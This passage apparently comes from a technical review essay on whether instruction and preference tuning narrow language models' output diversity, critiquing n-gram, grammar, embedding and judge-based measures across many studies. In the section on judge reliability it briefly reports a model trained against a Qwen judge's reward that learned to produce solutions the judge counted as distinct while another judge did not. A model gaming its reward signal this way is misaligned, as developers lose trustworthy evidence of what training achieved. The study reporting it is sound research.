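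The fall in style variance across stories is harder to interpret because the models received different prompts. The base model received only the opening of each story, while the tuned models also received an instruction to continue it in the same style. When Li and colleagues gave the base model that instruction too, its variance on a matched set of *New Yorker* stories dropped from 3.02 to 0.70. The final model scored 0.37 on the same set, so the instruction alone accounts for almost nine-tenths of the apparent fall there. The instruction made little difference on the other two collections.

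That objection doesn't apply to the theme scores, since the instruction slightly raised the base model's score. But the scores measure movement within a single continuation. If five continuations each advanced in equal steps through a different plot, the scores would not reflect that variety. The fall from 0.096 to 0.081 therefore shows a change in pacing and doesn't directly measure how many different stories the model tells.

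The tuned models' stories are calmer than the base model's, but their mix of emotions is more varied. Li and colleagues report the shares of seven groups of emotions (six families and a remainder), from which label entropy can be calculated. It is 2.58 bits for the human continuations but only 1.86 for the base model's, because conflict alone accounts for almost half of the base model's sentences. Entropy rises to 2.45 bits after SFT, then falls slightly to 2.43 after DPO and 2.39 after reinforcement learning.

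The tuned models adapt less to the story they are continuing. The share of sentences with conflict, surprise or curiosity differs by 17.8 percentage points between the most and least emotional collections of human stories, but by 3.3 points in the final model's continuations. This is a loss of variety across prompts, and some of it is probably a loss of content, since a story's emotion depends partly on what happens in it.

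### What low token entropy implies

If tuning lowers a model's token entropy far enough, its outputs must become less varied in every respect. Mohammadi made this kind of argument from an experiment with Llama 2. Token entropy, averaged over 100 continuations of the sentence about a startup's chief executive, was 1.48 bits in the base model and 0.96 in the chat model. Mohammadi said that outputs can't vary in meaning unless their tokens vary, and concluded that the chat model was "incapable of producing semantically diverse outputs".

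The argument correctly assumes that the entropy of a model's content, H(S), can't exceed the entropy of its whole texts, H(Y). A model whose texts carry 1 bit of entropy therefore has at most 1 bit of content. But Mohammadi's figures are averages per token, not entropies of whole texts.

To get the total for a text, one adds up the entropy at each token. If every continuation ran to the full 64 tokens, the totals would be

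- base model: 64 × 1.48 ≈ 95 bits
- chat model: 64 × 0.96 ≈ 61 bits

The true totals are higher, because Mohammadi counted only the five most likely tokens at each step. Even 61 bits is the entropy of a choice among about 3 × 10¹⁸ equally likely texts, while a choice among sixteen equally likely ideas has only 4 bits. The upper limit on how varied the content can be is lower for the chat model than for the base model, but still far too high to rule out varied content.

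Length can reverse the comparison. In Mohammadi's experiment with invented customers, the chat model's product reviews averaged 457 characters and the base model's averaged 109. If the same entropies per token applied to these reviews, and tokens were equally long in both, the chat model's reviews would have about 2.7 times as much total entropy as the base model's.

A model can also have low average entropy per token and still produce a full range of ideas. Suppose it writes 64 tokens about what to do at the weekend, chooses among eight activities with equal probability at one token, and has no choice at the other 63. Its total entropy is 3 bits, all of it in the content. The average is 3/64, or about 0.05 bits per token, roughly a twentieth of the chat model's. The average doesn't show where in the text the choices fall, which is what matters here.

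Token entropy alone can't show whether content narrowed. Even if the drop from 95 bits to 61 is accurate, all 34 missing bits could come from wording, as with the invented model A, or much of the loss could come from content. Because H(S) = H(Y) − H(Y|S), putting a lower bound on the variety of content also requires knowing how much wording varies among texts with the same meaning.

Mohammadi's invented customers are much better evidence that content narrowed. The base model's 100 customers included all 16 Myers-Briggs personality types and a wide range of nationalities, and their ages ran from under 10 to nearly 70. The chat model's customers had only six personality types and three nationalities, and all were aged 28 to 35. Almost all its reviews were enthusiastic, and they repeatedly used stock phrases such as "highly recommend". On this task, the chat model's content and wording were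 both less varied than the base model's.

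## What word and grammar counts register besides wording

A high lexical score does not always reflect varied wording, although all three views rely on reading it that way. *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models* (Guo, Shang and Clavel, 2024) tracks OLMo, an earlier relative of Olmo 3, through pretraining. The model's lexical diversity was exceptionally high at the very start, when it was untrained and still producing random tokens.

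A model's lexical diversity score can change with answer length, repetition and the exact formula used, as well as with word choice. A rise in vocabulary can also hide the fact that sentence structure has become less varied.

### More varied words in fewer kinds of sentence

Guo and colleagues compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of six models, most with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on continuing stories. They drew 10,000 prompts, took one story for each, and computed three scores:

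- **Lexical diversity** is distinct-n under another name (Unique-n), averaged over sequences of one, two and three words. To limit the effect of length, they drew 40,000 n-grams at random for each n.
- **Syntactic diversity** comes from a parser that links each word in a sentence to the word it depends on. The researchers kept only the parts of speech and the links, then averaged the distance between the resulting trees. Sentences with similar grammatical patterns lie close together.
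- **Semantic diversity** is the average embedding distance between sentences.

The instruction-tuned versions had higher lexical diversity than the base versions but lower syntactic and semantic diversity, with the larger drop in syntactic diversity. The researchers also scored OLMo at each stage of tuning. SFT hardly changed any of the three scores. DPO then raised lexical diversity and lowered syntactic diversity.

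So preference tuning can widen a model's vocabulary while narrowing its grammar. Shypula and colleagues did not measure sentence structure in their stories, so they would have missed such a loss there. Across the outputs that Guo and colleagues scored, lexical diversity correlated only weakly with syntactic diversity (0.13) and semantic diversity (−0.14). A study that reports only n-gram counts therefore gives almost no information about grammar, which is a large part of what people mean by style.

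The finding that grammar narrowed more than meaning is less certain, because the two scales have very different ranges. The table gives scores out of 100.

| Measure | Human stories | Instruction-tuned models' stories | Human texts across five tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical | 59.0 | 52.3 to 56.9 | 40.3 to 67.1 |
| Syntactic | 65.4 | 52.6 to 58.1 | 46.3 to 72.0 |
| Semantic | 44.9 | 41.9 to 43.9 | 42.5 to 47.3 |

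The five tasks include translation, news summaries, everyday dialogue and stories, yet the human semantic scores differ by less than 5 points, while the syntactic scores differ by almost 26. A 2-point drop in semantic diversity might therefore be a bigger change than a 5-point drop in syntactic diversity.

All of these scores also measure diversity across prompts, so a tuned model that picks up different words from each prompt can score well on vocabulary even if its responses to any one prompt vary little. Two of the six tuned models, from Mistral and Falcon, had gone through SFT only, so the stage-by-stage results for OLMo are better evidence about preference tuning, although they come from a single model.

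A comparison with human stories supports the idea that tuned models use a limited range of sentence patterns. Over 99% of the models' sentence trees fell within the region that human trees occupy, so the grammar was nearly always plausible. But the models' trees covered only some of the human ones, from 35% for Llama 3.1 to 75% for Qwen2.5 across the six models. The comparison didn't include the base versions, so it can't show how much of the gap comes from tuning.

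### A study in which both scores fall

In *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (May 2026), Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues reported that newer, instruction-tuned models have lower syntactic diversity and much lower lexical diversity than older base models. The lexical result appears to contradict Guo and colleagues because the two studies counted different things.

Gude and colleagues had models write the opening paragraphs of *New York Times* articles from the headline and the first three words. They analysed each sentence with the English Resource Grammar, a large set of rules written by linguists, and computed the entropy of the grammatical constructions and of the "lexical types". A lexical type is a detailed class of word, such as a transitive verb that takes a noun phrase as its object. Replacing "undermines" with "weakens" changes the vocabulary but not the lexical type. One model could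 therefore use a much larger vocabulary than another and still have lower lexical diversity by this measure, so both studies can be right.

The base and tuned models also differed in more than tuning. The base models were LLaMA, Falcon and Mistral models from 2023, while the tuned ones were Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.3, GPT-4o and a later Mistral model, which had different pretraining data and in some cases different sizes. The base models were also just given text to continue, whereas the tuned models were told to act as a professional journalist and write one paragraph of several sentences, with no title or bullet points.

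That difference probably matters, because the two groups wrote very different kinds of sentence:

| | Average sentence length, in tokens | Sentences of 15 tokens or fewer | Fragments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human articles | 22 | 32–33% | 12–13% |
| Base models, 2023 | 18–19 | 35–39% | 10–13% |
| Tuned models, 2025 | 26–30 | 1–4% | 2% |

A model that writes almost no short sentences or fragments also loses the constructions that mostly occur in them. Tuning could cause this, but so could an instruction to write a tidy paragraph. Even the two Mistral models with 7 billion parameters, the closest pair, were given different prompts, and the share of short sentences fell from 38% in one to 4% in the other. Giving the newer models' base versions the old prompt would have been a much better test.

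Some of the loss is in content. Gude and colleagues found that the newer models tended to avoid names, dates and measurements, and that GPT-4o rarely quoted anyone. The pronouns "I", "you" and "we" were typical of the older models, often inside quotations. A news paragraph without names or quotations has simpler grammar and less information, so a count of constructions can fall because the content has become vaguer.

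### How length changes the scores

To offset the effect of length on distinct-n, EAD divides by an expected number of different tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, that number is

- for 500 tokens: 50,000 × [1 − (49,999/50,000)^500] ≈ 498
- for 8,000 tokens: 50,000 × [1 − (49,999/50,000)^8,000] ≈ 7,390

The correction therefore raises the score by about 0.5% for a single answer of 500 tokens and by about 8% for a pool of sixteen such answers. This is far too little to offset the effect of length, because the formula assumes that every token is equally likely, whereas in English a few words such as "the" and "of" recur often. If the single answer contained 250 different tokens and the pool contained 1,600 (both numbers are invented), Distinct-1 would drop from 0.50 to 0.20 and EAD from 0.50 to 0.22, so almost all of the effect of length would remain.

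After the correction, a larger pool still scores lower on single tokens, but it scores slightly higher on long n-grams because the correction is too large for them. If the pool of 8,000 contained no repeated 5-gram, it would score 8,000/7,390, or 1.08, while a single answer without repeats would score 1.005.

This bias can affect training as well as measurement. In *Diverse, not Short*, Deshpande, Ghose and colleagues (2025) had models write five-sentence stories and then redraft them to be more varied. They used the pairs of stories for DPO, with the more diverse story preferred. They measured diversity by entropy, which tended to be higher for shorter stories. When they chose 3,000 pairs with an existing method that favours high entropy and ignores length, the preferred stories were on average 50 words shorter than the rejected ones. When they required the two stories in a pair to be within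 five words of each other in length, the average difference was about one word.

Deshpande and colleagues also found that the reward model they used to judge quality gave higher scores to shorter stories. The type–token ratio (the same measure as distinct-1) was the best of the easily computed substitutes for entropy they tried, but its correlation with entropy was only 0.20. Two measures both called lexical diversity can evidently rank the same stories quite differently.

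The length bias favours whichever model writes shorter answers. If preference-tuned models write longer answers, as Kirk and colleagues noticed on general instructions, n-gram scores will understate their variety of wording. If a base model runs on because it hasn't learnt to stop, the bias will make the tuned model look more varied by comparison. Readers can tell which happened only if a study reports answer lengths for each model.

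### Does the base model repeat itself?

Repetition may explain part of the rise in EAD on Olmo 3's stories, from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in Think. A score of 0.23 is very low for sixteen stories that are about quite different things, judging by embedding distance. The base model may be getting stuck in loops, repeating the same passage. A low temperature makes this more likely, and Karouzos and colleagues sampled at 0.6.

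Pooled EAD can't distinguish a phrase that occurs in two different stories from one that occurs twice in the same story. It is also very sensitive to loops, because the researchers let each answer run to 32,768 tokens. Suppose that a model writes sixteen stories of 500 tokens and no 5-gram ever recurs. The 5-gram score is 1.08. Now suppose that one of the sixteen gets stuck after 500 tokens and repeats itself up to the limit:

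- different 5-grams: still about 8,000
- total 5-grams: 15 × 500 + 32,768 = 40,268
- expected number with a vocabulary of 50,000: about 27,650
- score: 8,000/27,650 ≈ 0.29

One runaway story in a set of sixteen lowers the score from the top of the scale to 0.29, even though the other fifteen haven't changed.

Karouzos and colleagues didn't test for loops, but some of their results fit this explanation. The base model's four lowest EAD scores, from 0.23 to 0.31, are on stories, contested topics, difficult user requests (WildBench) and predicting a program's output. These tasks also have the longest answers, averaged over all 13 models. Length alone doesn't explain the low scores, because three of the final Think model's four highest scores are on the same tasks.

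The base model's recommended sampling settings provide another clue. With a temperature of 1.0, its EAD on stories rises by more than half, from 0.23 to 0.36, while its embedding distance rises by only 9%. Four of the five largest increases in EAD are on those same four tasks. On GSM8K, where answers are short, EAD falls slightly. This is roughly what we would expect if a higher temperature broke up loops in long answers. The higher temperature could also simply make word choice more random. Guo and colleagues found that raising the temperature increased lexical diversity in stories without consistently affecting semantic diversity.

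Either way, the temperature accounts for only about a fifth of the gap between the base model and Think. The rest could be repetition that remains at a temperature of 1.0 or a real difference in phrasing.

The published lengths are averages over all 13 models, so they don't settle the matter. The average story is 704 words long, which is consistent with one runaway story in sixteen if only the base model produced them, but not if the six RL-Zero models did too. Those six models also have low EAD scores on stories, from 0.29 to 0.40, so endless loops are unlikely to be the whole explanation. Shorter loops, such as a paragraph repeated three or four times, could still be common in all seven models.

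My reading of these numbers would be easy to check by generating the base model's answers again, then either scoring only the first 200 words of each story or comparing each story's individual score with the pool's.

### Why one study's scores are all near the top

On stories, Shypula and colleagues report EAD scores from 96 to 99 out of 100 for the Llama 3.1 8B family, including the base model. Karouzos and colleagues report 0.23 to 0.83 for Olmo 3. The models and sampling settings differ, but much of the gap comes from how each study computes EAD. Shypula and colleagues use four-token sequences in pairs of stories, while Karouzos and colleagues use sequences of one to five tokens in pools of sixteen.

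An invented set of sixteen 500-token stories shows how much this matters. The vocabulary again has 50,000 tokens, and the example ignores the few n-grams lost at the end of each story.

| Length of n-gram | Different n-grams out of 8,000 | EAD |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,600 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 5,600 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 7,400 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 7,800 | 1.06 |
| 5 | 7,900 | 1.07 |
| Average | | 0.82 |

Two of these stories contain 1,000 four-token sequences in total. If 980 of those are different, and the expected number of different sequences is 990, the score is 980/990, or about 0.99. The other method gives the same stories a score of 0.82.

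Each method has its own ceiling. Single tokens always recur in a large pool of English text, so the averaged score can't get close to 1 unless the longer sequences raise it. The tuned Olmo models, at 0.72 to 0.83 on stories, may already be near the highest score that ordinary prose can reach. With pairs and four-token sequences, almost any fluent text scores above 0.95, so even large differences in phrasing usually change the score by less than 0.05.

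Small faults can then look like differences in style. On stories, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B scored 2.7 points below Tülu 3 8B. If 3% of the base model's stories were loops, and all stories were equally long, about 6% of pairs would contain a loop and score around 0.5. That would lower the average by 3 points, more than the difference between the two models. Most of the gap disappeared when the prompt included two worked examples, which suggests that faulty stories, rather than a narrower choice of words, lowered the base model's score.

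Guo and colleagues' measure is less affected by this problem. They drew 40,000 n-grams from 10,000 stories, or about four per story if the stories are similar in length, so a story that repeats itself rarely contributes the same phrase twice. Loops are therefore less likely to explain their finding that tuned models use more varied words. This finding also makes the rise in the other two studies more believable, though it doesn't support the size of that rise.

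### Varied vocabulary, repeated openings

An accurate measure of vocabulary can still miss the sameness that readers notice. In *SlopBench*, Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh (2026) tested 18 recent models in September 2026 on 112 writing tasks across emails, essays, social posts and workplace chat. They sampled up to ten answers per task from each model, 19,928 in total.

They measured vocabulary with MTLD, roughly the number of words a text runs before its share of different words drops below a set level. All 18 models scored higher than the human texts in all four domains. Some of the human texts were very short, which can distort the score, so email is the fairest comparison. The human average for email was 101.5, and the models ranged from 107.3 for GPT-5.4 Mini to 149.8 for Grok 4.5.

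The same models often began their answers identically. For each task, Roongta and colleagues found the most common first five words and the share p of the N answers that started with them. They averaged p over the tasks and rescaled it:

score = 100 × (p − 1/N) / (1 − 1/N)

A score of 0 means no two answers to a task begin alike, and 100 means they all do. The scores ran from 24.8 for DeepSeek V4 Pro to 91.2 for Mistral Large, which correspond to about three and nine of the ten answers per task sharing an opening. Greetings such as "Hi Carol" account for little of Mistral Large's score, since removing greetings and headings only lowered it to 90.0. Mistral Large's vocabulary was about average for the group.

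These results are compatible because MTLD measures variety within a text, while the opening score compares different answers to the same task. A model that wrote the same richly worded email ten times would do very well on MTLD and get an opening score of 100. Only the opening score is a per-prompt measure, and it covers just the first five words of each answer. It requires an exact match, so it misses openings that differ by a word.

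The vocabulary result that Roongta and colleagues report doesn't conflict with what Gude and colleagues found, though Roongta and colleagues present it as the opposite. The earlier study's "lexical diversity" concerned grammatical classes of word rather than vocabulary. That study also compared models with human texts, using *New York Times* articles, though Roongta and colleagues write that it didn't.

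*SlopBench* also doesn't show that tuning caused either pattern, since it includes no base models. Its human texts are old emails, blog posts, tweets and chat messages, not answers to the same 112 tasks, so they don't show how often ten people writing the same email would begin it with the same five words.

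## How well embeddings and judges register meaning

Most of the evidence that tuning narrows content comes from embedding distance, and much of the rest comes from language model judges. Neither measures meaning directly, so several groups of researchers have tested these scores on texts whose content they controlled, or compared them with people's ratings.

### Sets that people wrote to differ in content

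Tevet and Berant ran the most direct test in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* (2020). They asked crowdworkers to write five responses to a prompt, as different as possible in content and structure. Each worker then picked one of those responses and rephrased it five times without changing its content. For the prompt "So what did I miss in the first 20 minutes?", a varied set of answers included "Pretty much everything" and "Why do you even care?", while a rephrased set included "Not much" and "It was pretty dull".

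Workers wrote 100 sets of each kind for each of three tasks: ending a short story, replying to a Reddit comment and completing a three-word opening from a film. The table shows the share of sets that each measure sorted correctly with the best possible cut-off. Guessing would sort about 50% correctly.

| Measure | Story endings | Replies | Completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct-n | 77% | 67% | 68% |
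| Embedding distance (Sentence-BERT) | 90% | 79% | 81% |
| Human ratings of diversity | 95% | 81% | 89% |

Embeddings measured differences in content better than n-grams on every task, and human ratings did better still, though only slightly on replies. Distinct-n did better than chance even though the workers varied their wording in both kinds of set, because new ideas tend to come with new words. To remove this overlap, Tevet and Berant selected 3,000 sets from a larger collection so that distinct-n had no correlation with content. On the replies in that subset, the best embedding measure still had a correlation of 0.6 with content, compared with 0.7 for human ratings. Embeddings therefore capture some differences in content that counting shared words does not.

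This supports using embedding distance to study tuning, but the test was easy. The responses were about a sentence long, and each comparison was between five ideas and one. A drop from five ideas to four would be much harder to detect.

Tevet and Berant also varied the sampling temperature of language models. N-gram scores correlated more strongly with temperature (0.76 to 0.91 for distinct-n) than human ratings did (0.69 to 0.81). They concluded that temperature mostly changes form. The difference in correlations is modest, but the conclusion fits results from the Olmo 3 base model, whose EAD on stories rose much more with temperature than its embedding distance did.

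### Paraphrases and nonsense

Zhang, Peng and Bollegala (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation*, tested diversity measures on a task in which a model must write a sensible sentence using given words, such as "dog", "walk" and "park". They took sets of four sentences and replaced some with paraphrases of others, which reduces the variety of content. They also made low-quality sets by asking for nonsense or shuffling words.

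GPT-4o rated the diversity of each set from 1 to 5, with instructions not to count nonsense as variety. The researchers then checked how often each measure agreed with GPT-4o about which of two sets was more diverse. They only compared sets of similar quality. These are the results for sentences by GPT-4-turbo:

| Measure | Sensible sets | Low-quality sets |
|---|---|---|
| Self-BLEU (up to three words) | 73.5% | 27.6% |
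| Distinct-4 | 61.7% | 65.9% |
| Embedding distance | 72.3% | 80.7% |
| Vendi Score on embeddings, with extra weight for rare items | 80.2% | 81.1% |

On sensible sentences, self-BLEU agreed with GPT-4o's diversity ratings about as often as embedding distance did. On low-quality sets, it agreed far less than 50% of the time, so it usually gave the higher diversity score to the set that GPT-4o rated less diverse. The advantage of embeddings also depends on the task. When models explained why a statement made no sense, every measure agreed with GPT-4o between 73% and 78% of the time.

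These comparisons hide how highly embeddings score nonsense. The average embedding distance was 26.8 for the original sets, 17.5 for sets in which three of the four sentences said the same thing, and 42.0 for nonsense. A model that writes nonsense can therefore look much more diverse by this measure than one that writes sensible sentences.

The score of 17.5 also suggests that rewording alone changes the vectors. Three of the six pairs in such a set still contain different ideas, so a measure that ignored wording should give about half the original score, or 13.4.

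### Solution strategies in mathematics

In *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked whether diversity measures can recognise different ways of solving a problem. They compared only correct solutions, so the final answer was always the same. Two solutions counted as different approaches if they used different mathematical tools, set up the problem differently or took a different viewpoint, such as coordinates instead of classical geometry.

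GPT-5.2 sorted the solutions by approach, and the researchers built sets of four, spreading the approaches as evenly as possible. They compared sets that differed by one approach, at three levels of difficulty. The last column below follows from how they built the sets.

| Tier | Approaches in the less varied set | Approaches in the more varied set | Pairs with different approaches, out of six |
|---|---|---|---|
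| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 against 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 against 5 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 against 6 |

A measure succeeds when it gives the more varied set a higher score. Lee and colleagues tested bigram distance, self-BLEU, embedding distance and two measures designed for mathematics. All five did well at Tier 1 and much worse at Tiers 2 and 3. The researchers concluded that the measures can distinguish one approach from several but detect finer differences less reliably.

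Part of that drop occurs because the sets differ in four of their six pairs at Tier 1 but in only one at the higher tiers. With fewer differing pairs, even a fairly good measure would make more mistakes.

The paraphrasing experiment is stronger evidence. Lee and colleagues rewrote solutions without changing the approach, for example by turning y = mx + b into mx − y + b = 0. These small changes put solutions with the same approach farther apart than solutions with different approaches, on both bigram distance and embedding distance. Solutions to the same problem also repeat its conditions and set-up, which makes different approaches look alike. Both measures were much worse at telling approaches apart on the problems with the most shared text.

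When the researchers compared single pairs of solutions, embedding distance was the weakest of three measures for all three models that wrote the solutions. Bigram distance was the strongest for two of those models. This reverses the order that Tevet and Berant found, probably because two solutions to the same quadratic equation share a topic even when they use different methods.

#### What training did to the strategies

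Lee and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5 base models with GRPO, using a reward for correct answers. The average number of approaches among 16 correct solutions fell from 2.30 to 1.79 in the 3-billion-parameter model and from 1.96 to 1.76 in the 7-billion-parameter model.

Another training method added a reward for solutions that shared few words with the others. It kept the text varied, but the number of approaches fell further, to 1.52 in both models. Pairs of solutions with the same approach accounted for 80.6% of the gain in textual diversity later in training. This closely resembles the invented model B, which suggested hiking in more ways, though here the developers directly rewarded varied wording.

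### Whole answers and human ratings

Most answers from tuned models are longer than a sentence and respond to questions with no correct solution. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 25 measures on such answers in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*. Eight people rated 90 pairs of answers to open-ended questions, with three ratings per pair, scoring similarity of meaning and similarity of form separately from 1 to 5.

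The embedding similarity of whole answers correlated at 0.417 with the ratings of meaning and at 0.140 with the ratings of form, which was not significant. A second measure used the same embedding model but matched each sentence with the closest sentence in the other answer, and it reached 0.606 for meaning. BLEU, which only counts shared n-grams, reached 0.538.

These numbers are not firm evidence that BLEU or sentence matching is better. There were only 90 pairs, and the raters often disagreed about meaning. Their agreement score was 0.329 for meaning and 0.606 for form, where 1 is perfect. The researchers also left out the pairs with the highest and lowest embedding similarity, which tends to weaken a correlation.

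Embedding similarity can be high even when two answers disagree on a fact. In one pair, both answers explain what a linear graph is (a set of points joined in a row). The first correctly states that each end point has one connection. The second claims that every point has two, which would make a closed loop and contradicts its own example. The embedding similarity was 0.852, but the raters gave the pair 3 for meaning and 1 for form.

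Qiu and colleagues found that headings, lists and length, which people notice when they judge form, have little or no relation to embedding similarity. A tuned model's usual formatting is therefore unlikely to explain a large fall in embedding distance. More varied wording can't explain the fall either, because rewording tends to increase that distance.

Grammar might explain some of it. Across 500 pairs, embedding similarity correlated at 0.535 with similarity in the mix of parts of speech. This may be because similar content calls for similar grammar, or because embeddings respond to grammar itself. If they do respond to grammar itself, the narrower range of sentence structures that Guo and colleagues found after DPO would lower embedding distance even if the content stayed the same.

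#### Results by stage of training

Qiu and colleagues compared Olmo 3 Instruct with Tülu 3 after each stage of post-training. The average embedding distance between the two models' answers to the same question was 0.252 after SFT, 0.172 after DPO and 0.164 after reinforcement learning. The models also became more alike after SFT as measured by sentence matching and word overlap, but their use of headings and of stock openings and closings became more different.

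These are distances between models, not per-prompt diversity within one model, but the two have a mathematical connection. If distance is 1 minus the cosine, and every vector has length 1, then for each prompt

D(between) = ½ [D(within A) + D(within B)] + ½ |m(A) − m(B)|²,

where m(A) and m(B) are the average vectors of the two models' answers. The last term can't be negative, so the average distance within the models can't exceed the distance between them, apart from sampling error. The two models' own per-prompt diversity therefore averaged at most about 0.25 after SFT and 0.16 after reinforcement learning. This doesn't prove that it fell, because it could already have been below 0.16 after SFT, but it fits the fall that Karouzos and colleagues measured in Olmo 3 Instruct at the DPO stage.

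The Allen Institute for AI developed both models, so similar training data may explain why they converged. The models also shared more n-grams after DPO, so their wording converged too, and the result doesn't support the view that only content narrows.

The researchers did not treat the base models as a comparable training stage. They had to show these models three example answers to get usable responses, and their filter still rejected 9% to 24% of the outputs, compared with mostly below 4% for tuned models.

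### How embeddings can mislead in both directions

Answers to the same prompt share a topic, which makes them look similar even if their ideas differ. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, which re-examined *Artificial Hivemind* (2025). The earlier paper had reported that language models give very similar answers to open-ended questions, and had treated an embedding similarity above 0.8 as a sign of convergence.

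Schaeffer and colleagues found a median similarity of about 0.11 between answers to unrelated prompts. Answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same prompt had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of these pairs exceeded 0.8. The pairs in the original paper exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so the shared prompt doesn't account for all of their similarity.

In terms of distance, different ideas on one topic lie about 0.29 apart and unrelated texts about 0.89 apart. Sixteen entirely different answers to a prompt would therefore score only about 0.29. Suppose that some of the sixteen now drift onto unrelated subjects, as a base model's answers sometimes do:

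| Answers that drift off the topic | Average distance |
|---|---|
| 0 of 16 | 0.29 |
| 2 of 16 | 0.44 |
| 4 of 16 | 0.56 |

If tuning only kept four answers from drifting off topic, the average distance would fall by almost half, even though no relevant ideas were lost. These figures come from one embedding model and won't carry over exactly to others. Still, a fall of this size could mean that the tuned model has lost ideas, stopped drifting off topic, or both.

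Counting clusters of vectors can give the opposite impression. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 models and had a language model label what each answer compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of them. Among the 617 answers that offered a single metaphor, the effective number of comparisons was 1.86. Yet one clustering method found between 22 and 41 groups of vectors for each of the study's 12 topics. Counting groups gives a rare metaphor as much weight as the river, and the clustering may also split the river metaphors by phrasing.

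### The choice of formula and embedding model

The standard formula for turning a set of vectors into a diversity score may not be the best one. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* compared 21 ways to compute such a score. The researchers tested them on sets of 10,000 items that varied in the number of categories, how evenly the items were spread among them, or how far apart the categories were. The items were either simulated vectors or Wikipedia sentences grouped by article topic.

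Average pairwise distance, which most studies of tuning use, did well on the simulated vectors. On Wikipedia text, its correlation with the true order of diversity dropped to about half. The Vendi Score averaged 0.77 on that text, and Graph Entropy, which measures how evenly each item's distances to the others are distributed, averaged 0.88. The results also varied with the embedding model. Average distance detected the number of topics poorly with two of the three semantic models and reasonably well with the third.

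The researchers advise against average pairwise distance, but their test doesn't settle which formula is best for studying tuning, because the benchmark defines meaning as topic and sixteen answers to one prompt normally share a topic. Graph Entropy also has problems. Su, Velayuthan and colleagues (2026) report an example in *emb-diversity*, a paper on a software tool that computes such scores. When they mixed research abstracts into a set of news texts, average distance rose from 0.812 to 0.917, but Graph Entropy fell very slightly.

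Su and colleagues also compared 826 essays by people with 826 by language models, matched by question. They used one embedding model trained for meaning and another trained for style:

| Average pairwise distance | Human essays | Model essays |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic embedding | 0.825 | 0.824 |
| Style embedding | 0.348 | 0.089 |

The language models showed strikingly less variety of style than people, but their similar variety of content mostly reflects the range of questions. The researchers pooled essays on many subjects, so a model that could write only one essay per question could score just as high. The comparison doesn't measure how many different essays a model would write on the same question, and it doesn't separate base models from tuned ones.

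### How far to trust a judge

Language model judges agree well with people on clear cases. In the commonsense study, GPT-4o agreed with individual human raters on 80.6% of comparisons between sets, and the raters agreed only moderately with one another.

In the mathematics study, GPT-5.2 matched the human labels on 85% of 80 pairs of solutions. It was wrong on only two of the 64 pairs where the two human annotators agreed, so it must have differed from the final label on ten of the other 16, whose labels the researchers had settled themselves. The judge is reliable when people agree, and the disputed pairs may have no clear right answer.

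Judges also have biases. When Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4o which of two sets was more diverse, it chose whichever came second 87% of the time. They avoided this by having it score each set separately.

Poor quality can also lower diversity ratings, as Tevet and Berant noticed in a pilot study where people gave low ratings to varied sets of poor quality. A judge with the same bias would underrate the variety of a base model's stories. Shypula and colleagues' judge rated base models' stories the most diverse despite their low quality, so this bias can't explain the fall in diversity they found after tuning. If the judge did have the bias, the real fall would be larger than the one they measured.

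A judge becomes much less reliable when developers use its scores as a training reward. Lee and colleagues rewarded a model for producing solutions that a Qwen judge placed in different groups. During training, the number of approaches fell by 18% when counted by that judge and by 38% when counted by GPT-5.2, which wasn't used for the reward. The model had evidently learnt to write solutions that Qwen classed as different but GPT-5.2 did not. The studies of tuning used judges only to score finished outputs, so this problem doesn't affect their results directly.

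These checks covered short sentences and mathematics, so they support judgements about stories only indirectly. Stories are much longer, and people may disagree more about what counts as the same idea in them.

### The level of meaning changes the result

Each of these tests uses a different definition of meaning: the topic of a sentence, the point of a reply or the strategy of a solution. As with the weekend activities, the choice of definition affects the result and can reverse a trend.

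| Texts | At one level | At another level |
|---|---|---|
| Metaphors about time | Subject: always time | Comparison: effectively 1.86 different ones |
| Correct solutions before and after GRPO (3 billion parameters) | Final answer: the same throughout | Approach: down from 2.30 to 1.79 |
| Answers from different models, 2024 to 2026 | Whole answer: distance down 10.0% | Sentence by sentence: distance up 9.6% |

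The last row comes from Qiu and colleagues, who compared one open model per year from each of five families. According to the whole-answer embedding, the families were converging. According to sentence matching, their answers were drifting apart in detail. Both can be true if the models increasingly cover the same ground but make different specific points. (The models also differ in size and design, so the trend can't be attributed to tuning.)

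Schaeffer and colleagues also define a further level of a metaphor, what the comparison asserts about its subject, but they did not label answers at that level. One river metaphor may describe time as carrying people along, and another may describe it as never returning. A poet might count these as two ideas even though both answers have the same label.

Choosing a finer level doesn't solve the problem, because the levels don't always nest. Two solutions can use the same strategy but reach different answers if one contains an arithmetic error. Two stories can share a theme but not a plot, or tell the same plot, one as a tragedy and the other as a joke.

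In the dispute about tuning, this matters most for stories. Shypula and colleagues' judge compared themes, and the embedding distance that Karouzos and colleagues used responds strongly to topic. Both studies therefore give good evidence that tuned models write about a narrower range of themes. They give much weaker evidence about plot, because neither labelled what happens in the stories.

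## Whether the loss remains when poor outputs are removed

Embedding distance gives high scores to nonsense, so some of the variety that tuning removes may have no value. A base model drifts off topic, writes programs that crash and gets sums wrong, and each failure can differ from the others. Researchers have dealt with this by checking whether the lost answers were useful, by weighting answers by quality, or by discarding failures before measuring diversity. For programs, the result reverses depending on how failures are handled.

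### Several answers packed into one

Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, argue that tuned models lose less variety on open-ended questions than they seem to. They say tuning suppresses irrelevant and unhelpful answers and combines the useful content of several base-model answers into one longer answer.

The researchers compared the base and chat versions of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. The prompts were 434 yes-or-no questions on controversial topics and 50 open-ended requests, such as to name the greatest woman in history. Each model answered every prompt five times. They also tested the base model with three example answers in its prompt and no further training.

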